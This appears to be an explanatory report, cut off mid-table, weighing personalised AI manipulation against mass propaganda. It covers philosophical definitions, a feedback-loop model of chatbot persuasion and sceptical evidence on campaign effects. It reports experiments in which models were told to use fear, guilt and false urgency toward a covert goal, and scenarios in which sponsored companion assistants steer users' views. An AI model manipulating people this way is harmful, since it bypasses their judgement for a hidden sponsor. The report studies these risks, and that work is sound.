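# Whether personalised AI manipulation is a different risk to society from mass propaganda

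## What counts as personalised manipulation, propaganda and a distinct risk

Personalised AI manipulation is the use of AI systems to steer people individually, with methods tailored to each person, in ways that bypass their judgement. Some writers regard it as the main danger of generative AI. The technologist Rosenberg (2026), for example, thinks adaptive conversation is far more dangerous than fake articles and videos spread at scale. Others argue that it is old propaganda with a cheaper tool, or that whoever controls the models and channels shared by whole populations poses the greater danger.

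### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Most people can tell the two apart in easy cases, but philosophers disagree about what makes the hard cases manipulation. What a chatbot would have to do to count as manipulative depends on the answer.

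*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential account of manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting that person's weak points as a decision-maker. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Persuasion is open by comparison, and so is coercion, which closes off options until only one makes sense. Deception is a special case of manipulation, but a manipulator can also avoid falsehoods and exploit temptation, guilt or the habit of following the crowd. In an example from the paper, a psychiatrist's contact details are advertised on a health website, which is unobjectionable. Showing the advert only to people the advertiser suspects of depression, at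 the hours when it expects them to feel worst, is manipulation, even if the advert contains nothing false.

Susser and colleagues argue that the harm of manipulation lies in the process. On their view, even a manipulator who gets someone to eat better does that person some harm, by making them act for reasons they cannot recognise as their own. Klenk and Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous. They argue that loss of autonomy does not follow from the definition of manipulation and that researchers need to demonstrate it by testing.

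The philosopher Michael Klenk goes further in *(Online) Manipulation* and rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. He gives several cases where it is visible. A father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She may see exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. A woman nearing thirty notices that advertisers have started sending her baby products. She understands why, but still begins to doubt her settled lack of interest in having children.

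He also has an argument that does not lean on examples. If manipulation must be hidden, a buyer who sees through a car salesman's flattery thereby brings it about that no manipulation took place. Whether the salesman manipulated anyone would then depend on how alert his customer was. Klenk thinks this puts the burden on the victim, and that it tempts governments to educate the public when they ought to restrain the perpetrators. (A defender could retreat to *attempted* hidden influence. That would deal with the salesman, though not with the father, who hides nothing.)

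Klenk proposes that manipulators choose a means of influence because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons. He first called this carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) because manipulators can plan carefully. Manipulation in this sense requires no intention, bad or otherwise, so a video recommender that selects whatever keeps people watching is manipulative regardless of what its designers intended. On this account, some people who offer only good arguments are also manipulative, such as a politician who reasons with voters purely because she thinks it will win her the election.

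The example of the politician becomes awkward once AI is involved. If a developer trains a language model to change minds, and the training happens to favour accurate facts, every accurate fact the model then produces looks like manipulation on Klenk's account. Klenk lists the risk of labelling generative AI too broadly as an open problem. The rest of this report therefore adopts only part of his usage. Influence can be manipulative even when it is not hidden, because a person can see someone exploiting a weakness and still give way. But when people receive reasons that hold up when they inspect them, this report calls it persuasion, even if a machine picked those reasons only for their effect.

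### Mass propaganda

Mass propaganda here means organised influence aimed at a whole population or large groups, mostly through messages that many people receive. Not every definition requires a large audience. A standard textbook definition, from O'Donnell and Jowett (2018) in *How to Analyze Propaganda*, is a "deliberate and systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions ..." towards the propagandist's ends. Under that definition, a party that used a chatbot to influence a single voter would already be making propaganda, and part of the sceptics' case against treating personalised manipulation as a different risk would be true by definition.

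The French sociologist Jacques Ellul drew the line differently. In *Propaganda* (1962), he argued that the propagandist has no interest in the lone individual and deals with people as averages, in terms of what they share with others. This is because winning people over one by one takes too long, and a person alone resists too well. He therefore wrote that "propaganda ceases where simple dialogue begins". The propagandist must still make each member of the crowd feel personally addressed, but does so with a message built for the average.

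Conversational AI removes the first of Ellul's reasons, since one organisation can now run a million dialogues at once. Experiments can test whether it also overcomes the resistance of a person alone. Ellul counted even the party canvasser on the doorstep as mass propaganda, because the canvasser speaks for an organisation and the householder is one of many people the organisation is targeting. A chatbot that argues with a million people under one set of instructions has a good deal in common with that canvasser, so personalised manipulation may be a branch of mass propaganda. Even if it isn't, a single campaign can be both, because "mass" describes the audience and "personalised" describes the method.

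### Five grades of personalisation

"Personalised" can describe anything from a letter with the reader's name at the top to an assistant that draws on a year of conversations with its user. An invented example helps to distinguish these degrees of personalisation. A town council proposes a water tax to pay for new pipes, and a group of large water users, who would pay the most, sets out to turn the residents against it.

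In grade one, everyone gets the same message. The group puts a leaflet through every door saying that the tax will cost each household £120 a year. Everyone can read it, the council can answer it, and the local paper can check the figure.

In grade two, each segment of the audience gets its own message. Pensioners get a leaflet about fixed incomes, landlords get one about their margins, and parents get one about the swimming pool the council could have built instead. This is the usual form of microtargeting, which means sending different messages to narrow groups based on data about them. Cambridge Analytica, the voter-targeting firm, claimed in 2016 to do something similar with personality traits.

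At grade three, the group sends a message written from one person's data. It knows that a 71-year-old widow has paid two bills late and belongs to a gardening club, so it sends her a letter about hosepipes and disconnection notices that nobody else in town receives. Campaigners could always write such letters by hand, but doing so for a whole town cost too much. Generative AI lowers that cost, and in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, the persuasion researcher Jacob Teeny calls the result "the industrialization of influence". The letter is still static, because it can't be adapted to the widow's reaction once it has been sent.

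Grade four is a conversation that responds to replies. The widow opens a chat window on a site about local bills and says that the pipes really are old. The system drops the argument about cost and asks whether she trusts the council to spend the money on pipes. She mentions some roadworks that dragged on, and from then on the conversation is about roadworks. This is a feedback loop, in which a system repeatedly tries to influence a person, observes the reaction and adjusts its next attempt. The system does not need to know anything about her beforehand.

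Grade five is a continuing relationship with a system that remembers the user. Here the water users have paid the maker of an assistant that has helped the widow with letters and recipes since her husband died. It brings up the tax unprompted on an evening when she is worrying about money, and again a week later. This assistant combines personalisation with personality. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Concepts in AI Governance Personality vs. Personalization* (2025) distinguishes the two. Personalisation means adapting to a user's preferences, behaviour, history or context. Personality is the system's human-like manner, which can bring risks of manipulation and emotional dependency even if the system remembers nothing. An experiment that adds memory to a cold and formal chatbot would test only personalisation.

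None of these grades is manipulative in itself. If the letter to the widow correctly sets out what she would pay, it is tailored persuasion. A leaflet that lies to the whole town about the state of the pipes is manipulation without personalisation. A higher grade is not necessarily more powerful either, since a good leaflet could beat a clumsy conversation. Real campaigns are likely to mix the grades. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Persuasion Pipeline* describes profiling, targeting, AI-written content, conversation and measurement as layers of one commercial system.

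### Five tests of a distinct risk

The claim that personalised manipulation is a different risk could mean several things, and people who seem to disagree about it may have different meanings in mind. The list below is this report's own way of organising the dispute, not a standard one from the literature.

1. *A different mechanism.* Does the influence work through something that a mass message cannot do, such as answering an objection or finding a private fear? If a chatbot turns the widow against the tax simply by giving her more facts, a longer leaflet might have done the same.
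2. *A larger effect.* Does it change people more than ordinary propaganda does? The answer can differ between the change per person reached and the change across the whole town, because a conversation moves only those who agree to have one.
3. *A different effect on the group.* Does the town end up in a different state, over and above the sum of changed minds? A leaflet through every door creates common knowledge: everyone knows about it, knows that others know, and knows that others know they know. A thousand private conversations do not.
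4. *Lower visibility.* Can journalists, opponents and regulators see what is going on?
5. *A need for different remedies.* Would rules made for propaganda and advertising, such as naming the sponsor, deal with the problem, or does it call for others?

The test of visibility is whether people other than the target can see the influence, whereas Susser and colleagues write about influence hidden from the target. Even if the widow's chat window displayed its sponsor's name in large letters, the council would still not know what messages she was receiving.

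The philosophical accounts give little support for a distinct effect on groups, too. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation threatens democracy, because a people can govern itself only if its members make independent decisions. That harm is serious, but it consists of the same harm to many individuals, and mass propaganda also causes it. Klenk describes a case that comes closer to a group effect. By this account, Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to Black American soldiers who defected. The soldiers knew that the promise was false, but white soldiers could not be sure that their Black comrades knew, and the army withdrew the Black units. This public message worked by undermining what the soldiers knew about one another. Anyone who claims that private messages have a special group effect has to show that they do a different kind of damage.

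Remedies, too, may work against some of these cases and not others. Susser and colleagues recommend less digital surveillance, more suspicion of personalisation as a reason for collecting data, and greater public awareness. Limits on data would hamper the letter to the widow and the assistant with its long memory, but would do nothing about the leaflet and little about a chatbot that learns all it needs from her replies.

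A risk can pass some of these tests and fail others. A distinct risk can also be smaller than a familiar one, so deciding whether a risk is distinct does not settle which risk deserves more attention.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Testing for a larger effect requires numbers, and almost all of them come from one kind of experiment. Suppose researchers recruit 400 residents and divide them at random into two equal groups. One group talks to a chatbot that argues against the water tax, while the control group talks to the same chatbot about gardening. Afterwards, everyone rates their opposition to the tax on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the groups were assigned at random, a clear gap between their averages is due to the conversation. If the control group averages 50 and the other group averages 56, the effect is 6 percentage points.

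Other researchers may use a seven-point scale, on which a shift of 6 spans the full range. To compare results from the two scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. Where answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. If the residents' answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 standard deviations. A shift of 0.3 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 is also 0.2 standard deviations.

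An average shift of six points could mean that every resident moved a little and nobody crossed the middle, or that one in ten moved by 60 points while the rest stayed put, so it does not show that 6% of the town changed sides. The figure also depends on what the control group did. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, an Oxford academic who studies the effects of AI on society, reports a British study with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations with AI moved attitudes by about 10 points against a control group. He also reports that the conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than static messages, which implies that a static message would have moved attitudes by roughly 7 points and the back-and-forth added about 3. The added 3 points are the more relevant figure for judging whether AI conversation differs from propaganda.

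What these experiments record is a change of mind, and the change looks the same on the scale whether reasons or tricks produced it. That is one cause of the shortage of evidence on manipulation proper. Another is ethical: researchers may not do real harm to volunteers in order to see whether a machine can. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, mention both difficulties, and their way round them was to measure the tactics and the results separately. (They treat manipulation as a subset of persuasion, so their "persuasive efficacy" covers both.)

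The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, fictional investment funds and fictional food supplements. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics to pursue a covert goal. They gave another version the same goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. The control group read one-sided information cards. A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% from the other.

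The extra manipulation had surprisingly little effect. On public policy, both versions beat the cards on most measures and did not differ significantly from each other. The model told to manipulate did strengthen more people's existing beliefs about the investments and reverse more people's preferences between supplements. But appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model argued for, while disparaging an out-group was associated with more. These are correlations, and may partly reflect the model using guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

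This evidence is too limited to conclude that manipulation adds nothing to persuasion. The experiments used stock tactics in short conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work. They also note that a study of individuals only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. In 1962 Ellul went further and dismissed American experiments on isolated people because they did not reproduce the real situation of propaganda, in which a person is alone but also part of a mass hearing the same thing. A stranger talking to a chatbot in a survey window is not part of such a mass, and has not had the months of acquaintance that would make the widow listen to her assistant.

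## The case that manipulation of individuals is the main danger

The technologist Louis Rosenberg considers adaptive conversation a greater danger than fake articles and videos, and he starts his case with salespeople. A good salesperson listens to a customer's reservations and adjusts her pitch, rather than handing over a brochure and waiting. Rosenberg has been thinking about machines that sell through conversation since at least 2005, when he filed a patent application for "conversational advertising". His list of *Writings* also includes an April 2016 essay on AI "Manipulating Humanity".

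### A conversation as a control system

In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023) calls the danger the AI manipulation problem and breaks it into four steps. The system influences one person, senses that person's reaction, adjusts its tactics to persuade better, and repeats the process. He concedes that this may sound abstract, but says "we humans usually just call it — a conversation".

The steps come from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how feedback can steer a system towards a goal. In Rosenberg's example, the owner of a house sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the actual one, and a thermostat adjusts the heat according to the difference. In the manipulative version, a person replaces the house, a language model replaces the thermostat, and a company or a government sets the goal.

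We can write out the loop using the earlier example of the widow, whom a group of large water users wants to turn against a new tax. Let sₜ be her real support for the tax at turn t of a conversation, from 0 to 100, and let g be the level the group wants. The system cannot measure sₜ directly, so it uses an estimate, ŝₜ.

1. *Message.* Given ŝₜ, the system picks the message mₜ that it predicts will bring her closest to g.
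2. *Effect.* Her support becomes sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, mₜ) + wₜ. Here f describes how she responds to such a message, and wₜ is everything else going on in her life.
3. *Feedback.* Her reply is rₜ = h(sₜ₊₁) + vₜ. It depends partly on what she now thinks (h) and partly on manners, tiredness and mood (vₜ).
4. *Adjustment.* The system uses mₜ and rₜ to revise its estimate to ŝₜ₊₁, and goes back to the first step.

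Suppose a system is trying to move a woman's view from an estimated 60 to a target, g, of 20. It argues about cost, she answers that the pipes really are old, and the estimate rises to 65. The system drops cost and asks whether she trusts the council. She complains about some roadworks, the estimate falls to 50, and the system keeps talking about the roadworks. A leaflet could make the argument about cost, but it couldn't change the subject in response to her answer.

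Rosenberg's own diagram is simpler. In it, the system compares its goal directly with the person's "measured behavior", as a thermostat compares its setting with the temperature, and there is no separate step for estimating what the person believes. This leaves out a difficulty, because a thermostat can measure temperature directly, but the system can only infer a person's beliefs from their replies.

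Rosenberg answers the objection that human salespeople already do all this by arguing that machines will be more perceptive, since they can detect fleeting facial expressions, faint changes in blood flow under the skin and small movements of the pupil. In a July 2023 essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), he also imagines machines keeping "persuasion profiles" that record whether facts, emotional appeals or insecurities work best on each user.

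Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, lists seven asymmetries between the machine and its user: familiarity, emotion, continuity, information, strategy, intelligence and authority. Several are less new than he thinks. Con artists also research their victims and fake smiles, and car dealers know more about cars than their buyers do. Only continuity has no good human parallel. A platform could use one AI character as a man's trainer at the gym and another as his waiter at lunch, and carry over what it had learned about him, while he took each for a stranger.

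Authority is an odd item on the list because it doesn't need a loop. Rosenberg expects people to defer to assistants they believe are cleverer than they are. If they do, one announcement from a trusted assistant to all its users would also work, which is closer to mass propaganda than to a salesman's conversation with one customer.

### The charge against policymakers

Rosenberg's complaint about governments has hardly changed in three years. In a May 2023 essay for VentureBeat, he reviewed the usual warnings about generative AI, including lost jobs, fake content and machines with a will of their own. He considered fake content a major but manageable risk, because watermarks or detection software could identify it. He thought most safety experts and policymakers were wrong to see generative AI "primarily as a tool for creating traditional content at scale". In his view, they were preparing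 for more propaganda aimed at broad audiences, when the new danger was manipulation targeted at individuals.

He mainly feared that these techniques could talk someone into believing that a perfectly safe medicine was part of a plot. In the VentureBeat essay, he wrote that using them to sell people trousers more efficiently was no great threat to society.

Rosenberg gave the latest version of his argument in January 2026, in a survey of experts on how societies might cope with AI. He wrote that policymakers "still" judge AI by how fast it can produce traditional targeted content such as fake articles and deepfakes. He now blames the habit of calling AI a tool. A bicycle is a tool because it amplifies the rider's effort and the rider steers. Rosenberg calls an AI assistant in glasses or an earbud a prosthetic, because it takes in what its wearer does and influences what the wearer does next.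 The wearer may not know whether he, the AI or the company behind it is steering.

The charge would be stronger with evidence about what policymakers believe. Rosenberg's main evidence, in the CEPA essay, was that the draft of Europe's AI Act addressed conversational AI only indirectly. His ranking of the dangers also relies on the claim that fake content is manageable, so anyone who doubts that watermarks will work has less reason to accept the ranking. His timeline has also slipped. In early 2025, in VentureBeat's *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you*, he predicted that AI agents would become this new medium by the end of the year, but in January 2026 he was still writing that such influence "will soon be deployed".

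### Mass control by individual means

The loop can also run through a newsfeed instead of a conversation. François Chollet, then an AI engineer at Google, described this version in *What Worries Me About AI*, an essay dated 28 March 2018 on Chollet's website. A social network observes what people do and chooses what they see. Any system that does both can treat human behaviour as a quantity to optimise, by showing people posts, tracking responses such as clicks, and changing what it shows them.

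Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018) summarises the tactics Chollet had in mind. A network could reward approved opinions with likes, perhaps from bots, and show users mostly hostile reactions to other opinions. It could also make its owner's favoured views look more common than they are. Under what Chollet called argument personalisation, it would show each user content that had already changed the minds of people with a similar psychological profile. Eventually it might write the content itself. Chollet thought none of this needed superintelligence and that "current technology may well suffice". The law review article *Machine Manipulation* similarly argues that platforms hold so much behavioural data that manipulating behaviour is a fairly simple task for existing AI.

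Chollet feared "mass population manipulation", and political control above all, so his position only partly matches Rosenberg's. The method works on people one at a time, but the danger is that one company does it to everybody. A week before the essay, he had singled out Facebook as uniquely dangerous in a Twitter thread, which Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) quotes. The journalist Glenn Greenwald praised the thread but pointed out that Chollet's own employer, Google, also exploited AI with little public oversight. Chollet called that lazy thinking and replied that Google had no comparable newsfeed. They were arguing about who controls the channel, which would hardly matter if the loop alone were the problem.

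Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, also describe how influencing individuals could produce a mass result. They define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. They point out that a celebrity can't film a separate advertisement for every fan, but a virtual romantic partner can tailor a sponsor's message to each user. In their example, the partner asks a user what he thought of an election debate he has just watched, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one of the candidates.

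The same paper also argues that the speed of AI persuasion is a danger. Ideas usually spread by some people persuading others, which takes time. A system that could persuade millions directly might change public opinion before political institutions had adjusted, which the paper calls an "ideological shock". In the worst case it describes, machines hold most of society's persuasive power, and people's beliefs come to depend on the few who run the machines, or on whatever the machines have an incentive to make people believe.

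Burtell and Woodside are more even-handed than Rosenberg about whether AI will be good at persuading individuals. An AI system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. It never tires, has no reputation to lose and can learn from every earlier conversation. But it has no body language and no personal experience of what it recommends, such as a restaurant, and people often distrust new technology. They also leave open whether people will conform to a machine in private as they do to the people around them.

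### Better, harder to notice, or deeper

Writers on this subject often make three claims together: that AI influence works better than older kinds, is harder to notice, and reaches deeper than belief. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, asks about a pitch that "is invisible, plays to your unique fears and vanities" and comes in the voice of a trusted friend. Evidence for one of the three claims need not support the others. Influence can work without being hidden, as when a father openly nags his daughter out of a trip, and a product placement that nobody notices may sell nothing.

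To show that conversation works better, an experiment has to keep the arguments the same and change only how they are delivered. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) cites one such comparison, in which arguments for the COVID-19 vaccine convinced people more when a chatbot delivered them than when a web page displayed them. This result favours conversation over text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the loop, because the chatbot may simply have held people's attention longer. Trials of tailored static messages test a separate factor, the use of personal data.

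Rosenberg illustrates unnoticed influence with a forecast set in a coffeehouse. A man wearing augmented-reality glasses looks away for a moment, and two simulated customers appear at the next table. They chat, and once his eyes show that he is listening, they start discussing a car they say they have just bought. His attention rises when they mention the engine, so they talk about performance. It fades when they mention the sound system, so they drop the subject. He takes them for real people and never speaks to them, but his pupils reveal his interest throughout. The scenario depends on glasses that can make simulated people pass for real ones.

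People can be quite alert when they talk to ordinary chatbots, and may even test them. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes 22 participants who talked to a human-like chatbot named Day. Eleven of them systematically tested what it could do. One told it "I love you" to see how human it was. Another invented a story about Spider-Man and a Confederate president, then went back to normal conversation to see whether Day would ask about it. Participants set limits even when they felt Day pushing the conversation along. This is only weak reassurance, because research volunteers are probably more suspicious than someone asking an assistant for a recipe.

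The claim that AI changes what people want and who they take themselves to be, more than it changes their opinions, is the most alarming of the three and has the least support. A survey about a water tax would not detect such a change. Klenk's case of the baby-product adverts is a small example, since the adverts unsettled what the woman wanted without giving her a new opinion.

Burtell and Woodside come close to this view. They borrow an older distinction between opinions, which are the answers people give to questions, and attitudes, which are inclinations to approach or avoid something, and they expect the most dangerous effects to come through attitudes. They also describe how a recommender system could change people's desires without being instructed to. A system scored on how well it predicts its users has an incentive to make them more predictable, and people with extreme tastes may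 be easier to predict. Researchers at Berkeley found that a recommender could shift the preferences of simulated users away from how they would naturally have developed. Burtell and Woodside say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

Their evidence from companion chatbots is more concrete but harder to interpret. The makers of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, designed it to maximise the number of turns in a conversation. By the company's own count, it reached 23 turns per session, compared with nine in text conversations between people. A user of Replika, another companion chatbot, described herself as "happily retired from human relationships". Replika may have changed what she wanted, but she may equally have wanted to retire before she used it, and we can't tell which from the quotation.

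"Deeper" sometimes refers to the ability to think at all. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* cites a writing study in which people who relied on AI from the start showed reduced brain engagement, even after they stopped using it. That would be a real harm, but nobody was steering the writers towards anything, so the study is not evidence of manipulation.

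Control theory suggests why changing people's desires would matter so much. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites William Powers's psychological theory that people are themselves control systems, acting to keep what they perceive in line with their goals. If so, Rosenberg's picture is incomplete, because the person being manipulated is also a control system and will counteract outside pressure that conflicts with their goals. A manipulator can keep pushing against that resistance or try to change the goals themselves. If the goals change, the person would then pursue the new ones without further pressure. That makes the deeper claim the most serious of the three if it is true, but firmly held goals are also likely to be the hardest to change.

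### What the loop can measure

A control system needs a measurable goal and readings frequent enough to correct its mistakes. A sale provides both, because the customer buys or doesn't, often within minutes, and the platform can record the result next to what it showed her. The last layer in the Center for Digital Democracy's account of digital advertising covers measurement and the "Closing of the Loop".

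A system that tries to change a political belief cannot directly check whether it has succeeded. The widow votes in secret, perhaps once in several years, and by then many other things have influenced her. In the meantime the system has only her replies. If she is tired and says "I suppose you're right" to end the conversation, the estimate drops to 35 while her real support is still 58. A system that learns from many such replies will become very good at getting people to agree with it in a chat window, but the water users paid for a change in people's actual views.

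*Risks from AI persuasion* takes the opposite view, that persuasion suits machine learning because the task is short and feedback is plentiful. This is plainly true of keeping people engaged. It is true of persuasion only if people's immediate answers are a good guide to what they will believe and do later.

Defenders of the loop can reply that the system does not have to learn from the widow's own vote. It could learn from surveys of thousands of people and apply the results to people like her, as in Chollet's argument about personalisation. This could work well, but it provides a good guess about a type of person, which is also what Ellul's propagandist wanted, since he dealt with people as averages. Campaigns can also aim at political acts that leave a record, such as donating, signing a petition or sharing a post. Better sensors would help less than Rosenberg suggests, since a widening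 pupil can show that a remark about the council interested the widow without showing that she agreed with it.

The loop is therefore most convincing for sales, scams and donations, where the system can count the money that changes hands. Rosenberg thinks sales are a minor matter and propaganda is the real threat, but his mechanism is weakest for propaganda.

### How hard minds are to change

Even perfect feedback cannot make a weak message persuasive. The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind* raised this kind of objection in March 2018, in reply to Chollet's thread. It quoted the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who cited an estimate that one additional advertisement shifts the votes of about two people in 10,000. The article added that Americans get their news from many sources and that polarisation had grown fastest among the elderly, who use the internet least. It argued that false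 stories fool people all the time, but that party loyalty is tied to identity, so getting people to switch parties is much harder than getting them to switch brands.

In an electorate of ten million, two in 10,000 is 2,000 votes, which could decide a close race. A hundred such advertisements would move 2% of voters if the effects simply added up, but the total would probably be smaller because the people who are easiest to move will move first.

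Chollet's thread already contained a reply, because it described a company that decides "over the span of many years" which news a person sees and whose updates reach them. Measuring the effect of one more advertisement does not show how much influence that kind of control has, or how much conversation has. Conversation did move attitudes in the British study that Felix Simon reports, although the study measured answers on a survey scale, not votes.

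If the manipulation takes place over a decade, however, the system would have to work out which of many thousands of posts had made the difference, while jobs, marriages and wars were also changing the person's mind. The term wₜ would far outweigh the rest of the equation. Researchers would have the same trouble, so the appeal to many years protects Chollet's claim from the evidence against it but also rules out most evidence for it.

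Mind Matters raised a different objection, that people can walk away. Supermarkets use lighting, layout and disorientation to make shoppers spend more, yet nobody panics about supermarkets, because shoppers know what is going on and can go elsewhere. This is a fair point about a newsfeed, which someone can close. It is less persuasive about an assistant that also writes a person's letters and reminds her to take her pills, because she would lose that help if she left, and she would first have to notice a reason to leave.

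Nyhan said that minds are hard to change en masse about "high-profile candidates and issues", which leaves open whether they are easier to change on less prominent ones. Few people have built an identity around a local water tax, an unfamiliar medicine, a minor candidate or a policy that nobody had heard of last month. Party loyalty gives little protection on such questions, and a system that adapts to each person would have more scope to change minds.

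## The case that AI persuasion adds little to ordinary propaganda

Sceptics can accept that a chatbot would change some people's minds about a water tax if they talked to it, but doubt that many people would. Simon thinks AI systems have become very good at persuading, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He writes that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whatever its purpose.

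### Where an attempt can fail

*Don’t Panic (Yet)*, a longer essay by Simon and Altay (2025), presents the research behind this view. Together, the sceptics' points describe four steps at which persuasion can fail: getting a person's attention, holding it, shifting a view the person already has, and leaving a change that survives competing messages.

A persuasion campaign loses people at every step, and the losses multiply. Suppose the water users text 10,000 residents an invitation to chat about their bills. If 2% open the chat, half of those stay long enough to hear an argument, one in ten of the listeners changes sides, and half of the changes last until the vote, the group gains 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 votes. A model twice as persuasive would gain ten. Survey experiments mostly measure how many listeners change sides, because researchers pay people to open the chat and stay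 in it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI persuaded best in long conversations full of information, and considers it unclear how many people would choose to have them outside a survey.

At least one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections tried a chatbot that canvassed voters by text message. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 targeted. Because some of the few who replied stayed so long, getting voters' attention looks like a bigger obstacle than holding it.

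People adjust their beliefs towards new information, but usually only a little. Simon and Altay point to fact-checks, which reliably correct false beliefs but barely affect how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote.

Even a large shift in opinion can fade. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that state colleges should charge undocumented immigrants the lower fees that local residents pay. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, but a month later the gain had shrunk to about 5. A three-minute video of a person making the case raised support by about as much at both times, so the conversation had no clear advantage.

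### Demand for falsehoods

Simon's argument goes back to *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), which argued that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Extra supply would matter only if false stories were scarce or if many people wanted them and couldn't find any, but anyone can already find them online for free. Even so, the average internet user consumes very few, and a small group of very active users consumes most of them. These users have the same access as everyone else, but they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they look for such stories.

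Conspiracy theories follow the same pattern. They are equally easy to find all over the world, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. The essay also has an arithmetical point. People see so much more reliable content than misleading content that AI would have to increase the appeal of the misleading kind 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of the reliable kind before it tipped the balance. (The evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and the essay allows that the effects could be worse elsewhere.)

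This is a good argument against the fear of a flood of fake articles, but Rosenberg also thinks those are the lesser danger. It has much less force against the danger he sees in adaptive conversations, because people can receive misinformation from an assistant without wanting it. The widow wants help with her letters, and demand for that kind of help is large. Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned the possibility that AI could form relationships with large numbers of people and then feed them falsehoods, but set it aside in a footnote as "entirely speculative".

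By 2025, the concern that AI companions could change people's politics was less speculative. Simon and Altay responded by comparing AI companions to romantic partners. Few relationships are closer than a long romantic partnership, yet there is little evidence that people change their politics much to match their partners. Couples mostly agree because people choose partners who already share their views. Where couples do grow more alike, it may be because they now share an income, a house or children. Simon and Altay therefore doubt that an AI companion would have more influence.

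The comparison with marriage is limited because most spouses aren't trying to change each other's politics. A wife who disagrees with her husband about taxes may mention it now and then, but she also wants to avoid an argument. The widow's assistant, working for the water users, would keep coming back to the subject. The evidence from marriage shows that closeness alone changes few political views, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a campaign makes use of closeness.

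### What ordinary campaigns achieve

Political scientists have studied ordinary campaigns for years and have usually found that they hardly persuade people at all. In 59 experiments published in 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed about 34,000 people advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect was similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for both attack and positive advertisements.

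Those people had at least agreed to watch, whereas Joshua Kalla and David Broockman looked at field experiments, which are randomised trials on people living their lives as usual. They combined 40 earlier trials of campaign contact and advertising with nine of their own. Simon and Altay quote their conclusion that the best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections "is zero". The average was zero in both sets of trials.

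Chollet replied to evidence of this sort that years of control over what someone sees could do what one advertisement can't. Simon and Altay cite a trial that partly tests this. Over eight months, 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each, and the advertisements had only small effects on who turned out to vote. In another trial, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. Commercial advertising is not much more effective, as spending 1% more on it typically raises sales by about 0.1%.

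The canvassing results are the most relevant because a canvasser listens and replies. If a responsive conversation were enough to change votes, campaigns would have learned this from canvassing long ago. But Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect applies to candidates in general elections, the sort of high-profile contest that Nyhan had in mind. In an earlier field experiment, the same two researchers found that doorstep conversations durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. So conversation can persuade people outside a survey, and it seems to be most effective outside the contests that campaigns spend most on.

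### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues used their results to estimate the cost of persuading one person. They divided the cost of reaching someone by the chance that reaching them changes their view. Their example of ordinary campaigning was a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip, which costs about 5 cents a view at election-time prices. They assumed that one view raises support by 0.05 percentage points, so gaining one supporter takes 2,000 views and costs $100.

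They recruited people to talk to the chatbot through two advertisements on Meta's platforms, one offering a dollar for a conversation, and through Prolific, a service that supplies paid survey participants. They assumed that every conversation would have the 5-point effect that remained after a month in their experiment.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
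|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
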